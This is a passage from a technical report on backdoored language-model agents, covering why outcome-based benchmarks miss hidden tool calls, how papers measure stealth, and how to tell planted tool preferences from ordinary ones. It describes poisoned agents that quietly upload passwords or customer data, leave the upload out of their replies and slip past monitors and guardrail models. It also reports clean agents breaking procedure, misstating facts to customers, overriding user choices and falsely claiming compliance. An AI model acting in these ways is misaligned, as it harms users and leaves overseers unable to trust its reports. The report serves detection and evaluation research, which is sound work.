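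Reinforcement learning gave more consistent results, and the backdoor changed little in most of these experiments. Syros and colleagues chose it to repair their agents partly because earlier work had found that a model forgets less when it trains on its own attempts than when it imitates someone else's. The same property would help preserve a backdoor. But in the only study that allows a direct comparison, Zhan and colleagues trained much less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They used 150 updates instead of 3,000, and a learning rate at most a hundredth as high, so their results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of training.

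## Why tests of results miss the backdoor

Developers mostly test agents by their results, and a backdoor that leaves the results unchanged passes every such test. Stricter scoring doesn't help, because a clean run and a corrupted one can produce identical results.

### Many paths, one ending

Write T for a trajectory and e(T) for its ending, meaning the final answer, the final state of the files and databases, or both. An outcome-based check gives the verdict

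V(T) = v(e(T)),

where v can be any rule for scoring endings. If a clean trajectory T and a corrupted trajectory T′ end the same way, then e(T) = e(T′), and therefore V(T) = V(T′). In the web server example, the ordinary agent and the one that also uploads the passwords give the same answer and leave the log as it was, so they get the same score under every possible v.

Benchmark designers chose this kind of scoring on purpose. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a conversation between an agent and a user can unfold in many ways, so τ-Bench counts any trajectory that reaches the target state as correct.

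Endings vary from run to run, so a tester might hope to find a difference over many tasks. Suppose the tester runs each of n tasks once, independently. Let δ be the largest difference, for any set of endings on any task, between the two agents' probabilities of finishing in that set. A test that wrongly flags a clean agent with probability α will flag the backdoored one with probability at most

α + nδ.

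If δ is 0.01%, n is 500, and α is 5%, the tester has at most a 10% chance of catching the backdoor. If δ is zero, the test is no better than flagging agents at random.

### What testers score

How much a check can catch depends on what the tester counts as the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, where an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the booking exists in the database.

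| What the tester scores | Example | Planted steps that can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answer | HotpotQA | steps that change the answer |
| Final state of a database, website or computer | τ-Bench, WebArena, OSWorld | unwanted changes to that state |
| Unit tests | SWE-bench Verified | steps that break the tested code |
| A model's judgement that the task is complete | open-ended tasks | steps that the judge sees and objects to |
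| The agent's own report | a user reading the summary | steps that the agent mentions |

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real software issue and runs the project's test suite on its solution, which passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Deleting the source files would make the solution fail, but uploading a copy of them would not. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a whole computer, inspects files, settings and database contents after the task. An upload changes none of these. It would show up only if the tester also logged network traffic, and that log would record the agent's intermediate actions rather than the final result.

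A full comparison of the final database with the expected one penalises every extra write, even a helpful one. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user, and only writes change the environment. In one airline task, the agent rightly refused to change a ticket and offered a new booking instead, which the customer accepted. The agent got full reward only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before it could make the booking. The comparison would therefore catch a backdoor that altered an order. It would miss the one in the shop agent trained by Boisvert and colleagues, which sends customer data to an outside server and leaves the shop's own database unchanged.

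A model acting as judge can catch more if it sees the trajectory. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), judging without the trajectory missed 44% of the safety violations that a fuller audit found across five models. However, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents' confident claims of success systematically mislead judges, though it studied failed tasks rather than hidden steps in successful ones.

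The agent's own report is the weakest evidence. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested whether agents follow a long workplace handbook. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. Nobody had trained those agents to hide anything, whereas the *SilentCall* agents had learned to leave the upload out of their replies.

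### A few failures in a large average

Some backdoors do spoil the result, and a test can still miss them because it averages over many tasks. Let p be the share of test tasks that contain the trigger. As before, A is the attack success rate, and c₀ and c₁ are the shares of correct endings without and with the planted behaviour. The backdoor lowers the overall score by

p × A × (c₀ − c₁).

Suppose 1% of 500 test tasks contain the trigger, and the agent fails all five. The score falls by one percentage point if a clean agent would have completed all of them, and by half a point if it would have completed half of them. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a score on 500 tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points, so chance alone could easily produce a drop of this size. The tester would need about 10,000 tasks for a one-point drop to be twice the standard error, and about 40,000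 for a half-point drop.

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than this because each task is expensive to build and run. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get medical care. With three runs per case, the 95% confidence intervals had a median width of 22 points.

Running more tasks, or listing the failures and looking for what they share, can reveal a backdoor that averaging hides, but only if the backdoor changes the result. If c₁ equals c₀, the expected drop in the overall success rate is zero for any number of tasks. If the planted behaviour lowers the success rate on triggered tasks from 42% to 35%, roughly the gap between the clean and poisoned shop agents, and 1% of tasks are triggered, the expected overall drop is 0.07 percentage points.

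### Eighteen benchmarks and no warning

Pallakonda and colleagues ran their *SilentCall* models on 18 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, language, tool use and safety. These are the average scores:

| Model | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned on clean copies only | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Poisoned, SFT | 45.5 | 55.4 |
| Poisoned, SFT then GRPO (two versions) | 45.6 and 46.2 | 56.1 and 55.6 |

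The poisoned 8B models score within 0.6 points of the original. The poisoned 4B models score 5.9 to 6.6 points below theirs, but this drop comes from the fine-tuning, since the 4B model trained on clean copies lost even more, 7.2 points. A developer who compared only the poisoned and original 4B models might wrongly blame the poison. A published model has nearly always had some fine-tuning, so a gap between its score and the original's is little evidence of poisoning. A comparison with a model that had the same fine-tuning without the poison would be more useful, but someone who downloads a model seldom has one.

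Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. That is true of the average scores but too strong for the individual ones. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the 4B model scored 67.3 after clean fine-tuning and 56.6 after poisoned SFT, a gap too wide to be sampling noise on some 10,000 questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the poisoned model scored higher, at 30.0 against 11.1. Because the differences go in both directions, a developer has no pattern to look for. They may also have nothing to do with the planted call, because the poisoned models trained on twice as many examples and there was only one clean model of each size to compare them with.

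The suite was also a poor way to find a hidden tool call, since only two of its 18 benchmarks test tool use. On τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, all the models scored below 8%, so a drop in score would be hard to see. The other, GTA, compares the model's tool calls with a reference trajectory, which is already a kind of check on intermediate actions. The 8B model scored 46.6 on it with poisoned SFT and 47.6 with clean fine-tuning. Checking intermediate actions also misses the backdoor when the trigger is absent.

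Pallakonda and colleagues then tried to use four of the benchmarks as a detector. If poisoning damaged a model's alignment in general, they reasoned, tests of honesty, bias and safety should show it. These are the scores for the 8B models, with the poisoned model trained by SFT alone:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
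| BBQ | avoiding social bias in answers | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | not refusing harmless requests | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

Without the clean fine-tuned model for comparison, the 11-point fall on TruthfulQA would look like damage from the poison. On XSTest, the poisoned models did better than the clean one at both sizes, whereas general damage would have made them do worse. The only large gap between poisoned and clean models is 7.7 points on BBQ, and it shrinks to 1.6 for the 4B models. Pallakonda and colleagues had only one clean model per size, so they could not rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

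They say the benchmarks missed the backdoor because they measure average behaviour, and the backdoor changes behaviour only when triggered. That is right, but most of the benchmarks would have missed it even if it had been triggered, because they score only the final answer. A multiple-choice test, for example, would give full credit to a model that answered correctly and also uploaded a file.

### Full marks for breaking the rules

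Tests of results also miss procedural violations by agents that nobody has poisoned. Cao and colleagues call it *corrupt success* when an agent reaches the correct final state but violates the required procedure. They ran three models on τ-Bench's retail and airline tasks and had a model judge check whether the agent in every run followed policy, described policy correctly, did what it said it did, reported data accurately, respected the user's wishes, and answered the user's questions.

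| Model | Retail: success rate | Retail: share of successes that were corrupt | Airline: success rate | Airline: share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 76% | 40% | 78% |

Judged by results, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks. If only successes without violations count, it loses by 16% to 27%. The judge seems fairly reliable, since Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and agreed with it on about 94%. But many of these violations are false statements to the customer rather than harmful actions. In one full-reward run, GPT-5 looked up a customer, found that she was a regular member, and still passed her to a human colleague as a Gold member because she had claimed to be one.

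*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found an even higher rate using AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check trajectories against them. Of the 58 trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward on τ²-Bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Most of the violations were minor. Across all 140 of the model's trajectories, successful or not, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Another model, o4-mini, committed a more serious violation in seven cases, changing a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was.

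These rates depend heavily on how many rules the checker applies and how strict they are. For the airline agent, AgentPex extracted more than 100 rules about output and workflow alone, including a ban on subjective comments. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted only actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It found such actions in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and in 4.1% when it left out tasks with ambiguous instructions.

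Newer models still break rules while reaching the required outcomes. In *BABA-Bench*, the simulation checks each action for permission and evidence as the agent takes it, so the count of violations doesn't depend on a model judge. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but only 52.5% of its runs did so without breaking a rule.

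Agents can usually complete a benchmark's tasks without breaking a rule. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran eight models four times each on 648 tasks, and for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without a violation. For only 5% did every successful run contain one. Those tasks may be impossible to complete without breaking a rule, which would be a fault in the benchmark.

Violations that achieve nothing are especially hard to detect from the final result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits, found 558 violations, but its outcome-based scoring missed 331 of them. In 285 of the missed cases, the agent tried something forbidden, such as contacting an off-limits machine, but never obtained what it was looking for, so the final result contained no trace of the attempt to score.

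### A violation is weak evidence of a backdoor

If results hide misbehaviour, a developer might turn to violations in the trajectory as a warning sign. But ordinary agents break rules so often that a single violation says little about whether anyone planted it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing a violation = odds before × P(violation | backdoored) / P(violation | clean).

The fraction is largest when a backdoored agent commits a violation in every run, which makes the numerator 1. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a backdoor, then finds one violation in one successful run. The table uses the rates above for clean agents, assuming none of the tested models had a backdoor.

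| Rate of violations in clean agents' successful runs | Largest possible increase in the odds | Probability of a backdoor, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (Sharma and colleagues) | 1.2 times | 1.2% |
| 28% (Vasudevan and colleagues) | 3.6 times | 3.5% |
| 4.1% (*Task Success Is Not Enough*, unambiguous tasks) | 24 times | 20% |

Even at the last figure, a backdoor remains unlikely, and all three figures are upper limits. A backdoored agent usually behaves well until the trigger appears, so the true numerator may be barely larger than the denominator. A preference for one translation service may break no written rule, and a search for violations would then miss it.

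The kind of violation matters much more than whether one occurred. Clean agents often add a sentence beside a tool call, but they seldom upload a user's passwords to an unknown server. Such an upload is strong evidence that something is wrong, though the cause could be an instruction planted on a web page rather than a backdoor.

### Whether a harmless path needs checking

There is a good case for judging agents by results, so one might object that a harmless path to a correct result needs no check. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct route. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes tests that compare an agent with a single reference path for the same reason. Even a test of results can be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus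 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution.

Some violations that AgentPex flags also look harmless. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added two prices without using the calculator tool that the rules required. If the sum is right, the user has lost nothing, and Sharma and colleagues ask whether such behaviour is a bug or a feature.

But the objection assumes that the tester can tell from the result that the path was harmless, which is often impossible. In the simplest case, the user pays a vendor twice what its rivals charge for an equally good translation. In one of the full-reward runs that Cao and colleagues examined, the agent charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to pay $69.

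A privacy breach is harder to repair, because nobody can recall a confidential letter once another company has a copy. In 164 of the 254 rule-breaking successes in *BABA-Bench*, the agent lacked a permission it needed, and most permission failures across the benchmark concerned the patient's consent. A patient can get the right walker from the right supplier and still object that the agent shared her medical records without asking. Taking the same steps with real records would cause harm that a test with invented patients does not.

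Users may also care who does the work, even when price and quality are equal. A law firm may have a contract with one translation service or a client who forbids another, and some people prefer not to give a particular company their business. A test of results can miss it when an agent overrides a user's choice, as in another of Cao and colleagues' full-reward runs. A customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate. The airline's system rejected the certificate, so the agent switched to a gift card without asking. The benchmark happened to expect a gift card, so the run counted as a complete success.

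A path check can protect these interests while accepting any sequence of steps that stays within the agreed price, sends data only where the user has allowed, and uses vendors the user has accepted. It needs a record of the agent's calls, because the finished translation contains none of this information.

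## How stealth is measured

Most papers on agent backdoors call their attacks stealthy, but they use the word for four different properties, and a backdoor can have some without the others. The most important property for this report is that the agent still completes the user's task correctly during the attack, but papers test this property least often.

### Four properties under one name

- **Clean performance**: without the trigger, the agent does its ordinary work as well as a clean agent.
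- **Dormancy**: without the trigger, the planted behaviour does not appear.
- **Intact result**: with the trigger, the agent carries out the planted behaviour and still completes the task correctly.
- **Concealment**: when the planted behaviour occurs, the user or a monitor sees no sign of it.

A single paper can use "stealth" in two of these senses. Syros and colleagues define it as a low false-trigger rate (dormancy) but measure it by benchmark scores (clean performance). Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when task success and attack success are both high, but in an appendix they use the word for getting past guardrail models.

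A backdoor can stay dormant until triggered and still be visible to anyone who reads the agent's reasoning. In the main tests of the coding agents that Syros and colleagues trained, the agents almost never carried out the attack without the trigger, but when it appeared, they wrote in their reasoning that they had noticed it and were about to act. Leaving those remarks out of the training data cut the attack success rate on unfamiliar code repositories from over 84% in both models to 1.0% in the smaller one and zero in the larger one.

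### What the common measures count

Reveal and Bundling in the table below come from Pallakonda and colleagues. Emit rate and payload accuracy come from Syros and colleagues. "Payload" means the call the attacker wants the agent to make.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task success | correct runs ÷ all runs, trigger absent | clean performance | everything that happens under the trigger |
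| False-trigger rate | runs with the planted behaviour ÷ all runs, trigger absent | dormancy | requests that nearly match the trigger, unless the test includes them |
| Triggered task success | correct runs ÷ all runs, trigger present | how often the user gets a right result | whether the correct runs are the attacked ones |
| Reveal | replies that mention the hidden call ÷ all replies, trigger present | concealment from a user who reads only the reply | signs in the reasoning or the record of calls |
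| Bundling | hidden calls made beside the correct call ÷ all hidden calls | concealment from someone skimming the calls | whether the agent finishes the task |
| Emit rate | runs in which the agent writes the payload ÷ runs in which it meets the trigger | whether the backdoor fires | whether the payload works |
| Payload accuracy | average similarity of the written payload to the intended one, from 0 to 1 | how faithfully the agent reproduces it | whether a small error ruins it |
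| Detector's true positive rate | flagged malicious items ÷ all malicious items | how much the detector catches | how many false alarms it raises |
| Detector's false positive rate | flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items | how often it raises a false alarm | what share of its alarms are real |

Emit rate and payload accuracy measure the attack's reliability more than its stealth. They are still relevant to stealth because a malformed call may produce an error that someone notices. A payload with one wrong character in the server's address would score close to 1 on payload accuracy but fail to send the data to that server.

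Pallakonda and colleagues use "false positive rate" for two different measures. The first is how often the agent makes the hidden call without the trigger, and the second is how often their monitor flags a legitimate call. A low value is good for the attacker on the first measure and for the defender on the second.

ASR also depends on which runs are counted. Syros and colleagues count only runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. In one repository, that happened in 11 of 20 runs, and the agent carried out the attack in all 11. The paper reports an ASR of 100%, but the attack succeeded in only 55% of all 20 runs. The paper's table shows both numbers.

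Boisvert and colleagues seem to do something similar without saying so. For one test on airline tasks, they report an ASR of 82.08% ± 3.73 points and a task success rate of 14.67% ± 2.89 points. The standard error of a share p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). By this formula, the ASR fits 87 of 106 runs, while the task success rate fits 22 of 150. Most likely, the agent never opened a record containing the trigger in the other 44 runs. Over all 150 runs, the ASR would be 58%.

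### What each study recorded

| Study | Clean performance | Dormancy | Task success with the trigger present | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, translation | pass rate | no | yes, pass rate | no |
| Yang and colleagues, shopping | reward | yes | yes, pass rate and reward | an anomaly detector |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | benchmarks and correct calls | yes | only whether the agent made the correct call | replies, and a monitor of tool calls |
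| Boisvert and colleagues | probably, on τ-Bench | not reported | apparently on WebArena, unclear on τ-Bench | guardrail models |
| Syros and colleagues | two coding benchmarks | yes | no | no |
| Zhang and Pei | a conversation test | yes | no | filters on retrieved text |

Some of these entries are weaker evidence of stealth than they look. Zhang and Pei tested whether text from the attacker's server could get past filters on its way into the agent. That test gives little evidence of whether a monitor would notice the user's data going out. Yang and colleagues ran an anomaly detector on the agent's thoughts in the two attacks that change the purchase, but not in Thought-Attack.

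Every study in the table measured, or probably measured, clean performance. Developers see this when choosing a model, so it helps show whether they could end up adopting a poisoned one. But it doesn't show that the result stays correct under attack. If the false-trigger rate is zero, the planted behaviour never occurred in the clean runs, so their scores can't show how it affects a task. An agent that uploads a file when triggered could have the same clean score as one that deletes the whole project. The problem gets worse as backdoors become better at staying dormant, because this removes the few accidental firings that might have shown the damage.

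### Counting the attack and the task together

The claim that an agent serves the attacker and the user at once is a claim about single runs. The measure that fits it is the *joint rate*:

J = triggered runs in which the attack and the task both succeed ÷ all triggered runs.

J is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds and the final result is correct. It equals A × c₁, where A is the attack success rate (ASR) and c₁ is the share of successfully attacked runs that end correctly. None of the five papers reports J.

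Publishing A and the triggered task success rate S separately does not fill the gap. Suppose A is 80% and S is 50%. The two add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the runs must contain both successes, and at most 50% can, because only half the tasks succeeded. In general,

max(0, A + S − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, S).

Very different backdoors fit the same two rates. Here c₀ is the share of correct endings among triggered runs in which the attack failed.

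| Joint rate | c₁ | c₀ | What the attack does to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5% | 100% | attacked runs fail far more often |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | no visible effect |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0% | only attacked runs ever succeed |

Something close to the last row could happen if the trigger appears late in the task, because an agent that goes wrong early would neither reach the trigger nor finish the task.

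The gap between the bounds equals the smallest of A, S, 1 − A and 1 − S, so the separate rates are enough to estimate the joint rate well when either one is near 0 or 100%. Where the shopping agents of Yang and colleagues had an ASR of 100%, for example, the joint rate equals the pass rate. But in the poisoned-environment test that Boisvert and colleagues ran on WebArena, ASR was 91.7% and task success was 16.3%, so the joint rate could be between about 8% and 16%, even assuming that both figures cover the same runs.

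Multiplying the two rates gives the joint rate only if the two successes are independent. Zhang and Pei multiply rates this way to estimate how long an attack lasts over a conversation. They multiply the ASR (97%) by the chance that the attacker's text gets through the filters, then raise the product to the power of the number of turns. With the stricter filter, the product is about 79%, which leaves about 30% of conversations under attack for five turns in a row. If the attack succeeded in the same conversations every turn, the share would stay near 79%. They call their leakage estimates an upper bound because they assume a cooperative user, which is separate from the independence assumption.

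Attack success rate (ASR) can be multiplied by Bundling because Bundling counts only the runs in which the hidden call occurred. For the *SilentCall* models trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, the product is 95.8% at 4 billion parameters and 96.7% at 8 billion. These are the closest published figures to a joint rate of attack success and task completion, although they count correct calls rather than finished tasks.

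The joint rate mixes the attack with the agent's ability. An agent that completes a third of its tasks is unlikely to have a joint rate much above a third, even if the hidden call doesn't interfere with the task. A low joint rate therefore needs to be compared with clean success on the same tasks. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts behind the rate (attack and task, attack only, task only, neither), so that readers can calculate A, S, J, c₁ and c₀.

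### One evaluation from raw counts

Here is an invented example. A tester takes 100 requests and runs each one twice, once with the trigger and once without, which makes 200 tasks. The agent meets the trigger in all 100 triggered runs, and they turn out like this:

| Trigger present | Task correct | Task wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Attack fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
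| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The agent writes the hidden call in 84 of these runs. The call is exactly as intended in 80 of them. In the other 4 it is garbled, matching half of the intended call on average, and has no effect. The agent also writes the correct call in 77 of the 84 runs. It mentions the hidden call in two replies. Without the trigger, the agent completes 62 tasks and makes the hidden call once.

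A detector then reads the calls from all 200 runs. It flags 68 of the 85 runs that contain a hidden call and 6 of the 115 that don't.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean task success | 62 / 100 | 62% |
| False-trigger rate | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| ASR | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Triggered task success | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Joint rate | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| c₁, correct endings when the attack succeeds | 36 / 80 | 45% |
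| c₀, correct endings when the attack fails | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Emit rate | 84 / 100 | 84% |
| Payload accuracy | (80 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 84 | 98% |
| Bundling | 77 / 84 | 92% |
| Reveal | 2 / 100 | 2% |
| Detector's true positive rate | 68 / 85 | 80% |
| Detector's false positive rate | 6 / 115 | 5% |

Most of the attacked runs end with the task undone, but this backdoor would look very stealthy if a paper reported only the ASR, the false-trigger rate, Bundling and Reveal. Bundling is high because the agent usually makes the correct call, which is only one step towards a correct result.

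The 44 failures don't necessarily reveal the attack. This agent fails 38% of its tasks even when no attack is involved, so a user may not find one more failure suspicious. Intact results and concealment are separate properties here too, and a damaging backdoor is harder to distinguish from ordinary mistakes when the agent is less reliable.

The detector's rates also look better than they would in use, because 85 of the 200 runs contain a hidden call. If only one run in 1,000 contained one, about 1.5% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

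### The same request with and without the trigger

Running every request with and without the trigger makes this a *paired* test, which gives more information than the totals alone. Suppose that out of 100 requests, both runs succeed for 47, only the run without the trigger succeeds for 15, only the run with it succeeds for 3, and both fail for 35. Task success then falls by 12 points, from 62% to 50%.

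If the tester had used different requests for the two conditions, the standard error of that difference would be about 7 points, and luck in the choice of requests could plausibly explain the drop. With pairs, only the requests whose outcome changed matter. Writing b for the 15 and c for the 3, the standard error over n pairs is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which comes to about 4 points. The drop is now almost three standard errors, from the same number of runs.

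Pairing also corrects a bias that arises in comparing c₁ with c₀ if the backdoor fires more often on harder requests. In the example, tasks succeed 45% of the time when the attack succeeds and 70% when it fails, a gap of 25 points. Suppose that, without the trigger, the agent completes 48 of the 80 requests on which the attack succeeded, and 14 of the other 20. The attack then reduces completions on those 80 requests from 48 (60%) to 36 (45%), a loss of 15 points. The remaining 10 points of the gap arise because the other 20 requests were easier to begin with.

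Pallakonda and colleagues built such pairs, using 1,000 requests that differ only in the year. Their main test also used greedy decoding, which removes random variation between two runs of the same request. They could have calculated everything above if they had recorded whether the agent completed each task.

Syros and colleagues also came close to comparing the correctness of the agent's results with and without the trigger. For each of five repositories, they gave the agent the same harmless task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without. One of these tasks, reporting a package's version and purpose, would have been easy to mark, but they used the runs only to measure the attack and false triggers. Zhang and Pei could not separate the trigger's effect from the change of subject, because they took their triggered and clean requests from different subjects.

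Two controls make a paired test more convincing. The first is to run some requests twice without the trigger, which shows how often outcomes change by chance when the agent samples its words at random. The second is to give the triggered tasks to a clean agent as well, because a long notice inserted into a page might distract any agent. Yang and colleagues included this second control in their shopping experiments.

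Pairing requests with and without the trigger cannot help test the translation agent, because removing the trigger would leave no translation to do. A tester has to compare the agent's choice of tools with another agent's instead.

### What a reported zero rules out

Several of these papers report a false-trigger rate of zero, and the strength of that finding depends on how many runs produced it. If the planted behaviour never appears in n independent runs, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

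1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a single false trigger | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

Even at the 0.3% rate in the third row, a popular agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could make about 30 unprompted hidden calls daily, and someone could notice any of them.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Syros and colleagues report zero false triggers in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poisoning ratio in their main test. Each zero comes from 100 runs, made up of 20 runs on each of five tasks, with one task per repository. In the remaining combination, the agent made the attacker's call without the trigger in 5 of 20 runs on one repository and in none on the other four, so a 25% rate on that repository becomes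 5% when averaged across all five. If false triggers depend on the repository, as this suggests, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 100, and finding none across five repositories is compatible with false triggers in up to 45% of repositories.

Pallakonda and colleagues found no hidden calls in 12,000 trials of their clean models, the largest sample with a zero count in these studies. But those trials reuse the same 1,000 requests at different random settings, so for new requests it is safer to calculate the upper bound on the rate of hidden calls from the 1,000 requests. The zero is still believable because the clean models had never seen the attacker's call in training.

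## Telling a planted preference from an ordinary one

An agent that sends most of its translation jobs to one company is much harder to judge than one that uploads passwords, because it may have nothing wrong with it. Language models that choose among equivalent tools nearly always favour some of them, often heavily, even when no one has planted a preference.

### How uneven ordinary choices are

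Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured these ordinary preferences in *BiasBusters*. They assembled ten groups of five tools from the catalogue of web services behind ToolBench. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and each group came with 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. Models also tend to pick whichever tool is listed first, so the researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

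They scored the models by *total variation distance*, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ (|P_1 − Q_1| + … + |P_K − Q_K|)

P_i and Q_i are the shares of choices that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. The distance is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to turn P into Q. Blankenstein and colleagues compared each model's shares with an even split, in which every tool gets 1/K. With five tools, a model that spreads its choices evenly scores 0, and one that always calls the same tool scores 0.8.

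They calculated the same distance for positions in the list. Because the order of the tools rotates, the two scores distinguish a preference for a tool from a preference for a position. A model that always picks the first tool on the list scores 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions, while one that always picks the same tool scores 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions.

| Model | Distance from even choice, by tool | Distance from even choice, by position |
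|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

These are averages over the ten groups, and some groups were far more lopsided. For turning addresses into coordinates, every model relied heavily on a single tool. Five of the seven models had largely the same favourites, so if one clean agent prefers a vendor, others probably will too.

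ToolLLaMA is the most relevant comparison for the Translate_v3 experiment because it is the same 7-billion-parameter base model trained on ToolBench without an attacker choosing the proportions. Its choices already differed from an even distribution by 0.277.

### What drives the choice

Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features that the popular tools had in common. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, but it correlated only weakly with the selection rate, at 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. All seven features they tried, including the tool's age and the length of its description, together explained 39% of the variation for ToolLLaMA and 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. With only 50 tools, seven unrelated features would also explain about 14% by chance.

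Changing the listings gave clearer results. Gemini's choices moved by an average distance of 0.45 when the researchers replaced the tool descriptions and the explanations of each input with random text, and by 0.34 when they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group. Changing the names alone usually had less effect.

Newer models are just as sensitive to details of this kind. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on sets of tools whose listings differed in one part. The names and arrangement of the inputs had the largest effects. In the median case, after adjusting for list position, a model was about 46 times as likely to choose the tool with the more common arrangement. For example, two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field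 was called "to" or "recipient_id". The models chose the "recipient_id" tool in 1% to 10% of trials, probably because the name suggests an account number rather than an email address. When both tools came with the same explanation of the field, the gap disappeared.

This result and the one in *BiasBusters*, where scrambling only the information about inputs had the smallest effect, can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains each input, while Li and colleagues changed the inputs' names and how the tool grouped them.

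But some of the preference must come from cues other than wording that nobody has identified. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced names, descriptions and explanations with random text, the models still favored some options over others, and Gemini's distance from an even split rose above 0.4.

Training is one possible source of a tool preference, and Blankenstein and colleagues tested it. They continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool. The text consisted of blog notes, how-to guides and similar documents that repeatedly mentioned the tool, so it resembled marketing more than the example trajectories used in backdoor attacks. Before this training, the model chose the tool in 0.6% of 500 runs. The share rose to 12.2% a third of the way through training and was 12.8% at the end.

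That is a twentyfold increase, but the tool still got less than the 20% it would get from an even split. It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the subject of the text. A tool that starts near zero gains share from anything that weakens a model's preferences, and extra training of any kind might do that. Training a second copy of the model on text about a different tool would have distinguished the two explanations.

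### Companies' services in generated code

Coding agents make a similar choice whenever a program needs an outside service. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 coding prompts covering 30 kinds of application. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the models used different companies' services. The index is 0 when every provider gets equal use and approaches 1 when one provider among many gets all of it. The median was 0.80.

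Market share did not explain the models' preferences well. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the programs the models wrote for cloud hosting used its service. Amazon, with 32% of the market, appeared in over 30% of the programs.

The models also replaced services that users had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used a free speech-recognition library, and it rewrote the program around Google's paid service. The models made such replacements in 11,582 responses, or 2.0% of those in which the user supplied code. In a small human study, 87% of participants didn't notice the change and would have accepted the code. A substitution that benefits a vendor and leaves the user with a working result can therefore happen without a backdoor.

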